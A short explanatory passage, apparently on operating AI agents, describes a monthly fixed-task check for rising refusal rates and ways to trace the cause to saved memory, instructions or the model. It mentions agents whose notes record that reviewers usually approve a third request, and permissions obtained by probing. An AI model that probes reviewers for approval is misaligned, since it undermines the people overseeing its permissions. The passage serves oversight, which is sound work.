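The best check is to run the same small set of tasks every month under a fixed policy, using tasks with known compliant solutions. Suppose the agents used to average 0.5 distinct refused actions per task and now average 0.9. Since the tasks and the policy haven't changed, something else must have caused the increase. The operator can repeat the tasks with the agents' saved memory cleared, then with their old instructions, then with the previous model. If the average falls back to 0.5 when the memory is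 cleared, somebody should read the saved notes. They might contain a useful warning about a broken server, or a record that reviewers usually approve the third request.

Meanwhile, the team can keep approving grants that end with a task and stop approving longer ones. Agents with urgent work can continue, and any permission they obtained by probing will soon expire.
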